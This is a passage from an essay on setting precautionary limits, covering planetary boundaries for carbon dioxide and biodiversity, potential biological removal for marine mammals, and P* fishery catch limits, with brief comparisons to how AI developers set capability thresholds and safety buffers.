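The German Advisory Council on Global Change had made the opposite choice in 1995, when it proposed a tolerable range for the Earth's average temperature. It took the range of average temperatures in the late Quaternary, the recent geological period of ice ages and warmer intervals, and widened it by half a degree at each end. According to Rockström's supplement, the council chose broad limits to avoid excessively pessimistic demands on climate policy. The council also gave equal weight to a limit on cost, which it set at 5 percent of the world's economic output.

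Rockström's group set no limit on the cost of staying within the boundary. In the supplement, the group argues that ecological boundaries should be "non-negotiable" and that economic development should take place within them. It therefore considered the harm from a miss but gave no comparable weight to the harm from a false alarm. The group contrasts its approach with the "safe minimum standard" that some economists recommend for endangered species and similar cases, under which society keeps to the standard unless the social cost is unacceptably large. The safe minimum standard is closer to the position of an AI developer, which also has to weigh the harm from false alarms.

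Even people who agree to be cautious may disagree about how cautious to be. According to the supplement, regulators assessing health risks have typically used a risk of about one in a million, while one in 10,000 has been more common in environmental decisions. The supplement found no general rule for choosing the probability at which precaution should begin.

### Concentration or cumulative emissions

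The physicist Myles Allen objected to the control variable in a commentary that *Nature*'s publisher printed alongside the group's summary, and he developed the same argument in a talk a month later. Allen (2009), in *What will it take to avoid two degrees of warming*, argued that targets for long-term concentrations lead to badly posed scientific questions, and that a limit on the total carbon dioxide people ever emit is a sounder basis for policy.

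To choose a safe long-term concentration, he argues, scientists need to know how much the planet would warm if the air stayed at that concentration for centuries. Models that predict very different amounts of eventual warming can all fit the same historical record, so researchers could not easily rule out those that predicted the most. The record gives a better estimate of peak warming, the highest temperature the planet reaches if emissions stop and the concentration then falls. In 2005, according to a University of Oxford page, Allen's group proposed focusing on peak warming. The group provisionally estimated that people could emit one trillion tonnes of carbon in total and still limit warming to 2°C.

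Two papers in *Nature*, one by Allen's group and one by another team, soon supported this approach. According to RealClimate (2009), a blog run by climate scientists, both found that the odds of exceeding 2°C depended more directly on total emissions than on a target concentration or the rate of emissions. Warming is roughly proportional to the total, and it largely stops when emissions do. A limit on the total is also easier to apply. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* points out that businesses track their emissions but cannot easily work out what these mean for a target concentration.

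Rockström and colleagues replied that a limit of one trillion tonnes was another way of framing the climate boundary. Allen largely accepted this. In a blog post that a reader quoted in the comments on Climate Shifts' *Planetary boundaries*, he acknowledged that the two limits had "remarkably similar implications" and regretted the tone of his commentary. Neither the summary in *Nature* nor the commentaries had been peer reviewed, and he still thought peer review would have forced the group to qualify its reliance on a sensitivity of 6°C.

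Another reader, who defended the original variable, doubted that a trillion-tonne limit could rule out a runaway loss of the ice sheets, and feared it would help justify a continued steep rise in carbon dioxide followed by a rapid fall that might never happen. The doubt about ice sheets has some force. Allen's limit was designed to hold peak warming to 2°C, while Rockström's group was trying to protect ice sheets, which respond to warmth that lasts for centuries. A control variable that works well for one kind of harm may not be the best for another.

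Allen's variable also doesn't remove the need for a safety buffer, even though it made the science more certain. Allen (2023) said in a lecture that burning a trillion tonnes would leave a 50 percent chance of staying below 2°C. A limit at that level has no buffer, and anyone who wants better odds still has to choose how much better and lower the limit accordingly.

Cumulative emissions became a useful control variable because researchers found that warming rises in proportion to them. The nearest equivalent for AI is training computation, which a developer can count and control. But training computation has no such stable relationship with dangerous capability, so it is not a good control variable.

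The 2023 update kept the 350 ppm boundary.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) reviews a decade of criticism. Some critics question whether several of the other processes have a global threshold at all. Social scientists have also objected that the framework presents a decision about acceptable risk as a scientific discovery. This objection applies to carbon dioxide even if the threshold is real.

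Biermann and Kim use the example of a limit on pollution in a river or lake. If officials call it a policy target, they have to weigh cleaner water against other needs and answer to the public for the result. If scientists call it a natural boundary, experts determine the number, and officials only have to make sure that nobody exceeds it. This shifts power to the experts even if the number stays the same. The shift matters little for the ozone layer, since hardly anyone disputed the goal of restoring it. It matters more for fresh water and land, and possibly for the climate, where a limit may restrict how poorer countries develop.

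Almost all the 2009 authors were natural scientists, and they did not systematically ask governments or civil society for their views. Biermann and Kim accept that the group acknowledged its value judgements, but point out that this did not change how it carried out the assessment. Published caveats may also be lost when other people use the numbers. Legal Planet's *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009) complained that readers could easily pick up the figures without their uncertainty.

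Rockström and three other researchers replied to another critic in *Nature* in 2012 that it was a mistake to see the boundaries as a call for negotiations over "static limits". According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reply in Nature* (2012), they described the boundaries as a bid for governance that adapts as circumstances change. The 2015 update added that how societies develop is a political decision, which the framework does not dictate. Åsa Persson, one of the original authors, and the political theorist Jonathan Pickering later argued for a division of labour in which planetary boundaries inform "planetary targets" that people negotiate.

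The last reply is the most convincing because it gives the public a definite part in the decision. Accepting it means giving up the claim that boundaries are non-negotiable, at least in their exact position. Scientists can reasonably insist that a threshold exists whatever people want, but how far to stay from it depends on how much risk people will accept. Governments have already negotiated one such limit, the 2°C target, which they adopted in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Rockström and colleagues had described that target in 2009 as a product of scientific projections, value judgements and political realism.

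This criticism applies more strongly to AI developers. Rockström's group had no power to impose its boundaries and no obvious commercial interest in where they were set. An AI company sets the limit for its own products and may lose customers if it adopts strict safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer a high threshold.

Later work has tried to make the value judgements easier to see. The Earth Commission (2023), an international group of scientists, sets separate "safe" boundaries, meant to keep the Earth stable, and "just" boundaries, meant to limit people's exposure to significant harm. The just boundaries can be stricter where people would suffer before the planet became unstable. But experts still propose both, and Biermann and Kim doubted that the framework had yet shown how experts, citizens and governments could share the decision legitimately.

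## The biodiversity boundary: a limit where no threshold may exist

Scientists could point to a plausible threshold for carbon dioxide, the loss of the large ice sheets, but ecologists disagree about whether the loss of plants and animals has any global threshold. Rockström's group still proposed a boundary for it in 2009, and later updates have twice added or replaced a measure used to set that boundary.

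### Three control variables

The group began with the extinction rate, setting the boundary at 10 extinctions per million species per year, with a zone of uncertainty from 10 to 100. At the boundary rate, a group of roughly 10,000 species, such as birds, would lose one species a decade. Biermann and Kim report that the actual rate was already above 100 per million. Legal Planet complained that the scientists called their figure "a very preliminary estimate" but presented it as a firm limit on human activity.

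Other scientists objected that extinction rates have varied widely over time, that the data are limited, and that one number may not represent all of biodiversity. The ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, added that the rate depends on the period over which it is averaged, since it jumps briefly whenever the last member of a species dies. Polynesian settlers in Hawaii eliminated so many species that even the global rate for the decade would have been exceptional. The ecologists saw no reason why losses on remote islands should cause a global collapse, or why the speed of loss should matter more than the total.

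In response to such criticism, several scientists, including some of the original group, proposed measuring the variety of evolutionary lineages and the range of functions that species perform. Will Steffen's team adopted much of this in the 2015 update. But they had no good worldwide data on either, so they kept the extinction rate and added the biodiversity intactness index as an interim measure. The index compares the average abundance of many species with their abundance in undisturbed habitat. The team set the boundary at 90 percent, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30 percent because they had little evidence of how the index relates to the functioning of the Earth as a whole. Danger might begin after a loss of anywhere from 10 to 70 percent.

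That caution was easily lost in news coverage. When Tim Newbold and colleagues used the 90 percent figure in a 2016 study of land use, The Scientist reported that biodiversity had fallen below "safe levels".

The 2023 update replaced the intactness index with the share of plant growth that people take. Net primary production is the plant matter left over after plants have met their own energy needs, and almost all other life on land depends on it. People reduce what is available to other species by harvesting plants and converting land to less productive uses. Another scientist had proposed a limit based on plant growth years earlier, arguing that it was easier to measure worldwide. The 2023 update set the boundary at 10 percent of pre-industrial plant growth and estimated that people were already taking about 30 percent.

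| Introduced | Control variable | Boundary | Zone of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Extinctions a year per million species | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2015 | Biodiversity intactness | 90% | 90% down to 30% |
| 2023 | Human use of plant growth | 10% | 10% to 20% |

The newest variable is easier to measure, but it describes the pressure on ecosystems, while the intactness index describes their condition. Changing the variable also makes it hard to tell whether scientists have become more or less worried. By contrast, outsiders could directly compare the 2009 and 2015 zones for carbon dioxide because both used the same scale.

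### The case against a global threshold

*Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (Brook, Ellis and colleagues, 2013) describes several ways an ecosystem can respond to a pressure such as farming. The damage may grow in proportion to the pressure, in which case there is no threshold to stay below. It may grow slowly until feedbacks set in, and then much faster. Or the ecosystem may shift into a different state and stay there even after the pressure eases.

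Brook and colleagues accept that local ecosystems have tipping points. When people clear a forest, for example, animal populations may decline steadily until only 10 to 30 percent of the habitat is left, then collapse because the remaining patches are too small and too far apart. The dispute is about whether the world's ecosystems together have a tipping point. A global tipping point is more likely if regions face similar pressure and respond alike, and if changes spread quickly between them.

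Suppose the world's land is divided into 100 equal regions, and each abruptly loses half its wildlife when the pressure on it reaches a tipping point somewhere between 0 and 100. If the tipping points are spread evenly over that scale, each one-point rise in pressure tips one more region, so global wildlife falls steadily, half a percent at a time. If every region tips between 49 and 51, global wildlife halves almost at once.

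Brook and colleagues argue that the real world is closer to the first case. Climate and land use change unevenly, ecosystems respond differently, and oceans and mountains keep most species from spreading. Some distant regions do affect each other. For example, farms in the western United States fed migrating snow geese, whose growing numbers then damaged Arctic ecosystems. But such links seem to be few. Total plant growth on land stayed fairly stable over the half-century before 2013, even as people converted more land than ever.

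The stability of plant growth doesn't rule out a threshold at a higher level of pressure. A global biological threshold is more plausible when one cause acts everywhere at once. Coral reefs seem to have disappeared worldwide about 200 million years ago, probably because carbon dioxide from geological sources made the oceans warmer and more acidic. But if that is how a global collapse would happen, carbon dioxide is the natural thing to limit, and it already has a boundary.

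Montoya and colleagues went further, arguing that neither theory nor data support the existence of a biodiversity threshold below which ecosystems stop working properly, and that every number proposed for the boundary is therefore arbitrary.

### Whether a boundary needs a threshold

Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen replied in November 2017 that the critics had confused boundaries with tipping points. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*, they wrote that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that the 2015 update had listed it among the processes assumed not to have one. They included biodiversity in the framework because living things help regulate the climate, the water cycle and the flow of nutrients. They also defended the evidence for tipping points in individual ecosystems.

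This answers the charge that the framework depends on a global tipping point. But the misunderstanding was not entirely the critics' fault. Biermann and Kim note that the 2009 summary in *Nature* used the word "threshold" throughout, and that the 2015 update had to make the distinction explicit. Montoya and colleagues also quoted a talk in which Rockström called the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery "a very precise tipping point".

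The reply does not explain why the boundary should be 10 extinctions, or any other number. Rockström and colleagues had compared a tipping point to a cliff and a boundary to a fence near it. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm's second letter, *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, dismissed the image as entertaining but not useful, and asked the group to define its terms, units and methods of measurement. Their complaint is fair. The carbon dioxide boundary was based on an estimate of where a tipping point might be. If biodiversity loss has no tipping point, the boundary could be set anywhere, and the choice has to depend on how much loss people will accept.

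A limit chosen in this way can still be useful. Speed limits save lives even though no particular speed makes driving suddenly dangerous. But whoever sets the limit has to compare the harm on either side of it with the burden of keeping to it, and the reply doesn't include that comparison.

A safety buffer is also less valuable when there is no threshold. If damage rises abruptly past some point, a small measurement error can lead to disaster, so it is worth giving up a good deal to stay well below that point. Exceeding a limit slightly does only a little extra damage if the damage rises steadily. The same reasoning would apply to an AI capability threshold if the risk rose steadily with the help a model gives an attacker.

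The critics have since looked for signs of collapse. *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes* (Pimm, Davies and Gittleman, 2026) examined 1,623 series of African wildlife counts from the database behind the Living Planet Index, a widely cited measure of vertebrate populations. The index reports an average global decline of 73 percent over 50 years, or roughly 3 percent a year. In the African series with at least seven counts, average populations were growing or close to stable. Of the 14 species with the most complete records, only the black rhino, which poachers kill for its horn, was declining in most places.

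These results are good evidence against a general collapse of monitored wildlife in Africa, but weaker evidence against the boundary. Large mammals that people count regularly, often in well-managed areas, may do well while other species decline, and Pimm and colleagues stress that many of the species have lost most of their historical range. The framework also treats crossing a boundary as a rise in risk, not a sign of immediate collapse. The African data are therefore compatible with the framework, but it is also hard to say what evidence would show that the boundary was in the wrong place.

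### Searching for thresholds in field data

In 2020, nine researchers, including Montoya and Donohue, searched much more broadly. They combined 4,601 results from field experiments and observations, which other scientists had collected in 36 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Each result compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or species loss, with a less disturbed one. The researchers recorded how strong the pressure was and how much the ecosystem changed, for example in its plant growth.

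They ran three tests on each meta-analysis:

- **Any effect of pressure.** The responses changed as the pressure increased in 23 of the 36 meta-analyses. This can happen with or without a threshold.
- **A change in spread.** Near a threshold, sensitive ecosystems tip while robust ones do not, so their responses should become more varied. The spread changed in eight meta-analyses, but in two of them it narrowed, and in three it widened only under the most extreme pressure. The remaining three fitted a threshold. They concerned the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbial respiration.
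- **Two separate clusters.** If ecosystems shift between two states, their responses should form two groups. None of the 36 meta-analyses showed this.

Some ecosystems also changed more than fivefold under the weakest pressures. The researchers concluded that thresholds are rarely detectable and that data are unlikely to reveal a safe level of pressure.

This does not settle the matter, because their tests can miss thresholds in noisy data. In their own simulations, they created artificial data that contained thresholds, and the tests detected them reliably when the data were clean. As they added random variation, the test for a change in spread became much weaker, and the test for clusters soon failed almost completely.

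Variation between sites can hide a threshold. Suppose that crossing a threshold cuts plant growth by 40 percentage points, and that half the sites in a study have crossed it. If sites otherwise vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the results form two clear groups, one around no change and the other around a loss of 40 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points or more, the groups merge into a single hump, because two equal bell curves have separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. More data of the same kind would not reveal a second peak.

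Thresholds also disappear from pooled data when they lie at different levels. In the example of the 100 regions, every region changed abruptly, but the total fell in a straight line.

Four other researchers made this point in a published response and cited many ecosystems in which scientists have observed abrupt shifts. The original team accepted that such shifts occur, but replied that a case study is more likely to be published if it finds a threshold, so a list of known thresholds does not show how common they are. Both points are sound, and for most ecosystems it remains an open question whether a threshold exists. But a threshold that nobody can find in the data helps little in setting a limit.

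### Damage up to the line

Some scientists worried from the start that a boundary would encourage people to do as much damage as it allowed. The ecologist William Schlesinger raised this objection in a commentary published alongside the 2009 summary. As Time explained, pollution does cumulative damage even below a tipping point, so policymakers cannot safely allow pollution up to the limit. Schlesinger wrote that changes in global chemistry should alarm people "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon".

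A *Nature* editorial, quoted in the blog post *Great Johan Rockström presentation on planetary boundaries concept*, also warned against treating the numbers as targets, because governments tend to break environmental targets. It suggested setting limits well inside the range where damage still rises in proportion to pressure. Brook and colleagues added that a sharp line could cause fatalism among people who believe they have already crossed it.

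Montoya and colleagues gave an example from European forests, where advice meant to avoid a tipping point in timber production recommended planting hardier trees and thinning the existing ones. This conflicted with conservation guidelines and endangered old forests and the species that live in them. The tipping point concerned timber, so the case is only weak evidence about planetary boundaries in particular, but it does show that a limit designed to protect one thing can harm another.

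Rockström and his co-authors found the objection absurd. The extinction rate is 10 to 100 times the boundary, so people would have to transform how they manage land and sea to return to it. They pointed to the ozone layer, where the world crossed the boundary in the late 1980s, returned to the safe side under the Montreal Protocol and stayed there. They also asked why their critics praised the international target of protecting 17 percent of land, when governments could just as easily stop after meeting that target.

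The last argument is good because any numerical target may tempt people to do no more than it requires. The ozone example is less convincing. The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer rather than allowing countries to keep emitting them up to the boundary, so it does not show what happens when a limit leaves room for more damage.

The objection is more serious where people are still within the limit. When they have already exceeded a global limit, it gives them a reason to cut back. But a government could cite a 90 percent limit to justify degrading a forest that still has all its original wildlife. That would do little harm if damage rises sharply only beyond the limit, but if damage rises steadily, losing the first 10 percent does as much harm as losing the next 10 percent.

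### Local damage and global totals

A global limit also makes sense only if damage in different places can be meaningfully added together. Carbon dioxide emissions can be, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it. Biodiversity loss can't be added up in the same way. If one region keeps all its wildlife and another of the same size loses a fifth, the average intactness is 90 percent, which exactly meets the boundary, but the wildlife in the intact region doesn't pollinate crops in the damaged one.

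Linus Blomqvist, one of Brook's co-authors, made a similar argument about fresh water in Scientific American's *Walking the Line* (2012). The framework capped human use at 4,000 cubic kilometres a year worldwide, but Blomqvist thought it made more sense to manage each river basin separately, since saving water in a wet country does not help a dry one. In an analysis for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental policy think tank, he and his colleagues counted six of the boundaries, including biodiversity, as having no hard global limit.

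Rockström answered that a global shift occurs when enough local ecosystems have changed. This is true if "global shift" means a large total change. In the example of the 100 regions, the world ends up with half its wildlife, but the total passes no critical point on the way. The argument therefore supports preventing local damage but doesn't identify a global limit.

The 2015 update partly met the objection by applying the intactness limit separately to biomes and other large areas. Gains in one area could then no longer hide losses in another, though they could still hide losses elsewhere in the same area. The defenders also say the framework complements local conservation rather than replacing it.

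### Setting the limit by weighing false alarms against misses

A newer method does not need a sharp threshold. In *An Empirically Grounded Data-Driven Methodology for Setting Planetary Boundaries thresholds*, Ben Uri, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) divide the land into small grid cells. For each cell, they record the share of plant growth that people take and whether the ecosystem shows a particular sign of degradation. They then look for the level of human use that best separates degraded cells from healthy ones.

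They do this with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a standard way to evaluate a test that sorts cases into two groups. An analyst tries every possible cut-off and calculates the share of degraded cells it correctly flags and the share of healthy cells it wrongly flags. Plotting one share against the other gives the ROC curve. The invented figures below show how this would work for 200 degraded cells and 800 healthy ones.

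| Flag a cell if people take at least | Degraded cells missed | Healthy cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of plant growth | 10 (5%) | 480 (60%) |
| 20% | 30 (15%) | 240 (30%) |
| 30% | 80 (40%) | 80 (10%) |
| 40% | 120 (60%) | 24 (3%) |

A common rule is to choose the cut-off with the largest gap between the share of degraded cells caught and the share of healthy cells flagged. Here that is 20 percent, which catches 85 percent of the degraded cells and flags 30 percent of the healthy ones. The cut-off with the fewest mistakes is 40 percent, which makes 144, compared with 270 at 20 percent. The two rules give different answers because there are four times as many healthy cells as degraded ones, so the common rule treats each miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst who uses it is therefore making a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

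Ben Uri and colleagues repeat the process for several signs of degradation and take the median of the resulting cut-offs as the local limit. They then add up the cells that exceed their local limits to derive a global boundary. Their conference abstract gives no new value for that boundary.

The same curve can help scientists choose a control variable. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded cell has a higher value of the variable than a randomly chosen healthy one. This area is 0.5 for a useless variable, 1 for a perfect one, and about 0.85 in the example above. With intactness data for the same cells, scientists could test which variable better predicts degradation instead of relying on expert opinion.

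This approach partly answers the "no threshold" objection, because a cut-off can be useful even where damage rises smoothly. It also prevents good conditions in one place from offsetting damage in another. But somebody still has to decide how much damage counts as degradation, and how many cells may exceed their limits before the world as a whole has crossed the boundary. A good score also doesn't prove that human use of plant growth caused the degradation, since both may result from something else, such as poor soil management.

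The method also needs many cases in which the harm has already happened. Ecologists have plenty of degraded land to study but only one planet, so they can test local limits this way but not the global one. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes, so they cannot use the method to set a trigger.

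## Wildlife and fishery limits: a buffer calculated from measurement error

Anthropic meant its sixfold buffer to be the same size however good its tests were. Two American rules, one for marine mammals and one for fish, instead calculate the buffer from measurement error, so a poorer measurement gives a stricter limit. Unlike the plant-growth method, neither rule needs a record of past collapses.

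### Potential biological removal

Fishing gear accidentally kills many whales, dolphins and seals. In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to require an estimate of how many such deaths each population in US waters can sustain. This figure, the potential biological removal (PBR), is the largest number of animals that people can remove, on top of natural deaths, while still allowing the population to reach or stay at its "optimum sustainable population". This is a range, from the size at which the population adds the most animals a year up to its carrying capacity, the number its habitat can support.

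The formula multiplies three numbers:

PBR = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is a deliberately low estimate of the population. R_max is the population's maximum growth rate, which it approaches when it is small and food is plentiful. F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.

In the simplest model of population growth, the growth rate falls in a straight line from R_max in a tiny population to zero at carrying capacity. A population at half its carrying capacity therefore grows at half of R_max, and removing that fraction of the animals each year would hold it there. The other two terms keep the number of deaths below that level.

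The act requires N_min to give "reasonable assurance" that the population is at least that large. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, the government's current instructions, interprets this as the 20th percentile of the estimate, meaning a figure that the true number has about an 80 percent chance of exceeding. If a survey gives an estimate N with a coefficient of variation CV (the standard error divided by the estimate), then

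N_min = N ÷ exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

Suppose a survey estimates that there are 10,000 dolphins, with a CV of 0.3. N_min is then 10,000 ÷ 1.28, or 7,810. The default R_max for whales and dolphins is 0.04, and the default recovery factor for a population of unknown status is 0.5, so the limit is 7,810 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 78 deaths a year.

| Coefficient of variation | N_min | Deaths allowed a year |
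|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect count) | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 8,464 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 7,810 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 5,531 | 55 |

The estimate is 10,000 in every row, but the limit on deaths is 45 percent lower with the least precise survey than with a perfect count. Reducing the CV from 0.8 to 0.3 would raise the limit by about 40 percent, which gives the fishing industry a reason to support better surveys.

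The act also requires fisheries to reduce accidental deaths below this limit, to insignificant levels approaching zero. Regulators interpret that as 10 percent of PBR, according to *A stochastic model for estimating sustainable limits to wildlife mortality*. In the example with a CV of 0.3, that is about eight dolphins a year. This requirement partly addresses Schlesinger's worry about planetary boundaries, that a limit invites people to do as much damage as it allows.

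### Testing the rule on simulated populations

The 20th percentile and the factor of 0.5 came from computer simulations by the biologist Paul Wade. He described the method in a preliminary report, *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994* (Wade 1994), and published a fuller set of tests in 1998.

*Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties* (Punt, Siple and colleagues, 2020) describes two goals the rule had to meet in the 1998 tests. The rule had to give a population reduced to 30 percent of its carrying capacity a 95 percent chance of recovering within 100 years to its most productive size, typically half of carrying capacity. It also had to give a population already at that size a 95 percent chance of being at or above it after 20 years.

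In the 1994 version, each simulated population had a carrying capacity of 10,000 animals and grew according to a standard equation. Every four years Wade drew a survey estimate at random from a distribution around the true number, with a CV of either 0.2 or 0.8, and calculated PBR from that estimate alone. Each year he subtracted a number of deaths that varied but averaged PBR. He ran each case 1,000 times for 100 simulated years and counted how often the population met the goal.

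Wade set the two parts of the buffer separately. He began with imprecise but unbiased data and a recovery factor of 1, and found that the 20th percentile was low enough to meet the goals. An earlier proposal had used the 2.5th percentile with a recovery factor of 0.5, which would allow only 56 deaths in the dolphin example with a CV of 0.3. In simulations, that proposal left populations well above the required level, so Wade concluded that a smaller buffer might be enough.

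He then kept the 20th percentile and added errors to the data. In one trial the fisheries killed twice as many animals as the estimates showed. In others the survey found twice as many animals as existed, or the assumed growth rate was double the true one. He also tried surveys with a stated CV of 0.2 and a true one of 0.8, and surveys every eight years instead of every four. In 1994 a recovery factor of 0.65 for whales and dolphins and 0.50 for seals and sea lions met or nearly met the goals. In 1995 the government adopted 0.5 as the default for both groups in its guidelines, and Wade's 1998 tests supported that choice.

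The simple growth model shows why the rule needs a recovery factor as well as a low percentile. If removals under the rule take a constant share of the population each year, the population settles at the level where its growth rate equals that share. The table gives that level as a share of carrying capacity, for surveys with a CV of 0.3.

| Recovery factor | Survey correct on average | Survey finds twice the true number |
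|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 61% |

Using a low percentile of the population estimate is enough to keep the population above half of carrying capacity when the survey is right on average. It fails badly when the survey counts every animal twice, because a biased survey can still be precise, and the low percentile of a precise estimate is only slightly below the estimate itself. Halving the limit exactly offsets the doubled count.

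Wade tested the problems one at a time, but real surveys can have several at once. In 2020, Punt and colleagues, including Wade, combined them in a more detailed model that tracks animals' ages. With a factor of 0.5 and unbiased surveys, most cases still met the 95 percent goal. The main exception combined a CV of 0.8 with surveys that detected only part of a decline, as can happen when animals leave the edges of their range first and surveyors count mostly in the core.

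Bias in the survey did far more harm than imprecision, as one would expect, since the rule already corrects for imprecision. With a doubled count and a factor of 1, the simulated whales had no chance of reaching the goal. A doubled count with a factor of 0.5 gave results similar to an accurate count with a factor of 1. In the latter case, a whale population with a carrying capacity of 1,000 had only about a 40 percent chance of recovering within a century. The default factor therefore offers less protection against a doubled count than the earlier tests indicated.

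Some dangers in the simulations remained however low the limit on fishing deaths was set. If a disaster such as an epidemic had a 10 percent chance each year of killing half the population, the population had almost no chance of recovery, even with no accidental catches. *A stochastic model for estimating sustainable limits to wildlife mortality* makes the related criticism that the original defaults came from a deterministic rule. Punt and colleagues had already suggested considering a lower recovery factor for species whose survival varies a lot from year to year. For populations that are declining for other reasons, the government's guidelines require staff to warn that keeping deaths below PBR may not be enough.

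### Catch limits and the P* method

Fishery managers want people to catch fish, so they accept more risk. Since 2006, federal law has required the eight regional councils that manage US fisheries to set annual catch limits that allow for scientific uncertainty. They start from the overfishing limit, which is the catch from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield. Scientists can only estimate this limit, so a catch set at the estimate has about a 50 percent chance of being above the true limit.

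The P* method (pronounced "P-star") lowers the catch until that chance falls to a chosen figure, P*. It assumes that the ratio of the true overfishing limit to the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio forms a bell curve, with a median ratio of 1 and a standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale. The formula is

catch limit = estimated overfishing limit × exp(σ × z)

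where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the area below it. For a P* of 0.40, z is −0.253.

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) estimated σ at 0.36 for well-studied fish on the US west coast in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. They doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and doubled it again for stocks with poor data. For a well-studied stock with an estimated overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes and a P* of 0.40, the catch limit is 1,000 × exp(0.36 × −0.253), or 913 tonnes.

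| Quality of data | σ | Catch limit if P* = 0.45 | Catch limit if P* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.36 | 956 tonnes | 913 tonnes |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 913 tonnes | 833 tonnes |
| Poor | 1.44 | 834 tonnes | 694 tonnes |

This is the same calculation that produces N_min, with a different percentile. At the 20th percentile used for marine mammals, the limit for the well-studied stock would be 739 tonnes. A 40 percent chance of setting the limit too high may be tolerable for fish because one year of slight overfishing does limited damage and managers can correct it after the next assessment. The same risk would be a poor choice where a single error did permanent harm.

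### When scientists underestimate the error

Both rules leave too small a buffer if the measurement error is underestimated. If a dolphin survey's CV is estimated at 0.2 but is actually 0.8, the limit is set at 85 deaths instead of 55.

Fisheries scientists have good evidence that their stated errors are too small. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, a closely studied commercial fish, were made over 18 years, and their estimates of the weight of spawning fish in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Ralston and colleagues compared repeated assessments of 17 stocks and found that the average stated coefficient of variation was 18 percent, while the variation between assessments of the same stock was 37 percent. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had the largest disagreement between assessments, even though its stated error of 9 percent was tied for the lowest.

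A stated error covers the uncertainty within one model but not the chance that the model is wrong, for example about how many fish die naturally. Analysts who know little about a species often have to assume such values instead of estimating them, which leaves the uncertainty in those values out of the stated error. As a result, assessments of poorly studied stocks can appear more certain than those of well-studied ones.

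Ralston and colleagues therefore based σ on the disagreement between assessments. In the 1,000-tonne example, this roughly doubles the buffer, from about 45 tonnes to 87. They called their figure a lower bound because it omitted errors in forecasts and in the estimated sustainable rate of fishing. *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) repeated the warning, because σ was calculated from estimates of the past but used to set limits for the future. The Pacific council has since raised its default σ for the best-studied stocks to 0.5, which cuts the catch limit in the example to 881 tonnes.

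### Bias that a larger σ does not correct

The P* method assumes that assessments are right on average. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, argues that the review process can make assessments too optimistic even if every scientist is honest, because reviewers and managers tend to examine bad news more closely than good news.

Suppose that half of all assessments overstate the limit by 20 percent and half understate it by 20 percent. If managers accept every high result but repeat each low assessment once, half of the repeats will come back high. Three quarters of the final results will then be too high, and their average will be 10 percent above the true limit, even though nobody falsified anything and the repeated assessments were as good as the originals.

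Satterthwaite simulated two million assessments under milder and more realistic versions of this practice. He concluded that the bias was unlikely to fundamentally undermine scientific advice but could be as large as the difference between commonly used risk levels. With σ at 0.5, moving from a P* of 0.45 to 0.40 lowers the catch limit by about 6 percent. An upward bias of about 7 percent would cancel that reduction, so a council that thought it had accepted a 40 percent risk would actually face a risk of 45 percent.

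A member of the Pacific council defended the extra scrutiny, saying that managers and fishing communities need confidence in results that will cost them money. That justifies checking pessimistic assessments carefully, but not checking optimistic ones less. Equal scrutiny would remove this source of bias, whereas a larger σ would only lower the catch limit without showing how far off the assessments were. The marine mammal rule is better protected against bias because its recovery factor separately allows for it.

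### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Scientists estimate σ, but the regional council chooses P*, which is a policy decision. Under the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's rule (MAFMC, 2015), the council states an acceptable probability of overfishing, and the scientists use it to calculate the catch limit.

The councils are not neutral, since representatives of commercial and recreational fishing held 54 of their 72 appointed seats in 2022, according to Satterthwaite. But the law bars a council from setting a catch limit above its scientific committee's recommendation. A published P* also lets outsiders see how much risk the council accepted.

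But P* can mislead because it gives the chance of exceeding the limit, not the size of the excess. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach*, a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that P* alone does not describe all the risks of a rule. In the example above, both the well-studied and the poorly studied stock have a 40 percent chance of overfishing when P* is 0.40. However, the chance that the catch limit is at least 1.5 times the true overfishing limit is about 8 percent for the well-studied stock and 30 percent for the poorly studied one. A council that cared about severe overfishing would need a lower P* for the poorly studied stock.

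The marine mammal rule also contains a value judgement, though it is harder to see. Congress asked for "reasonable assurance" without specifying a probability. Wade used 95 percent in simulations, and the government's guidelines now present that figure as what the act requires.

### What the calculation needs

Both rules need something that scientists can count or estimate, such as the number of dolphins or the weight of a fish stock. To check whether a buffer meets its goal, the simulations also need a reasonable model of how the population grows and responds to losses.

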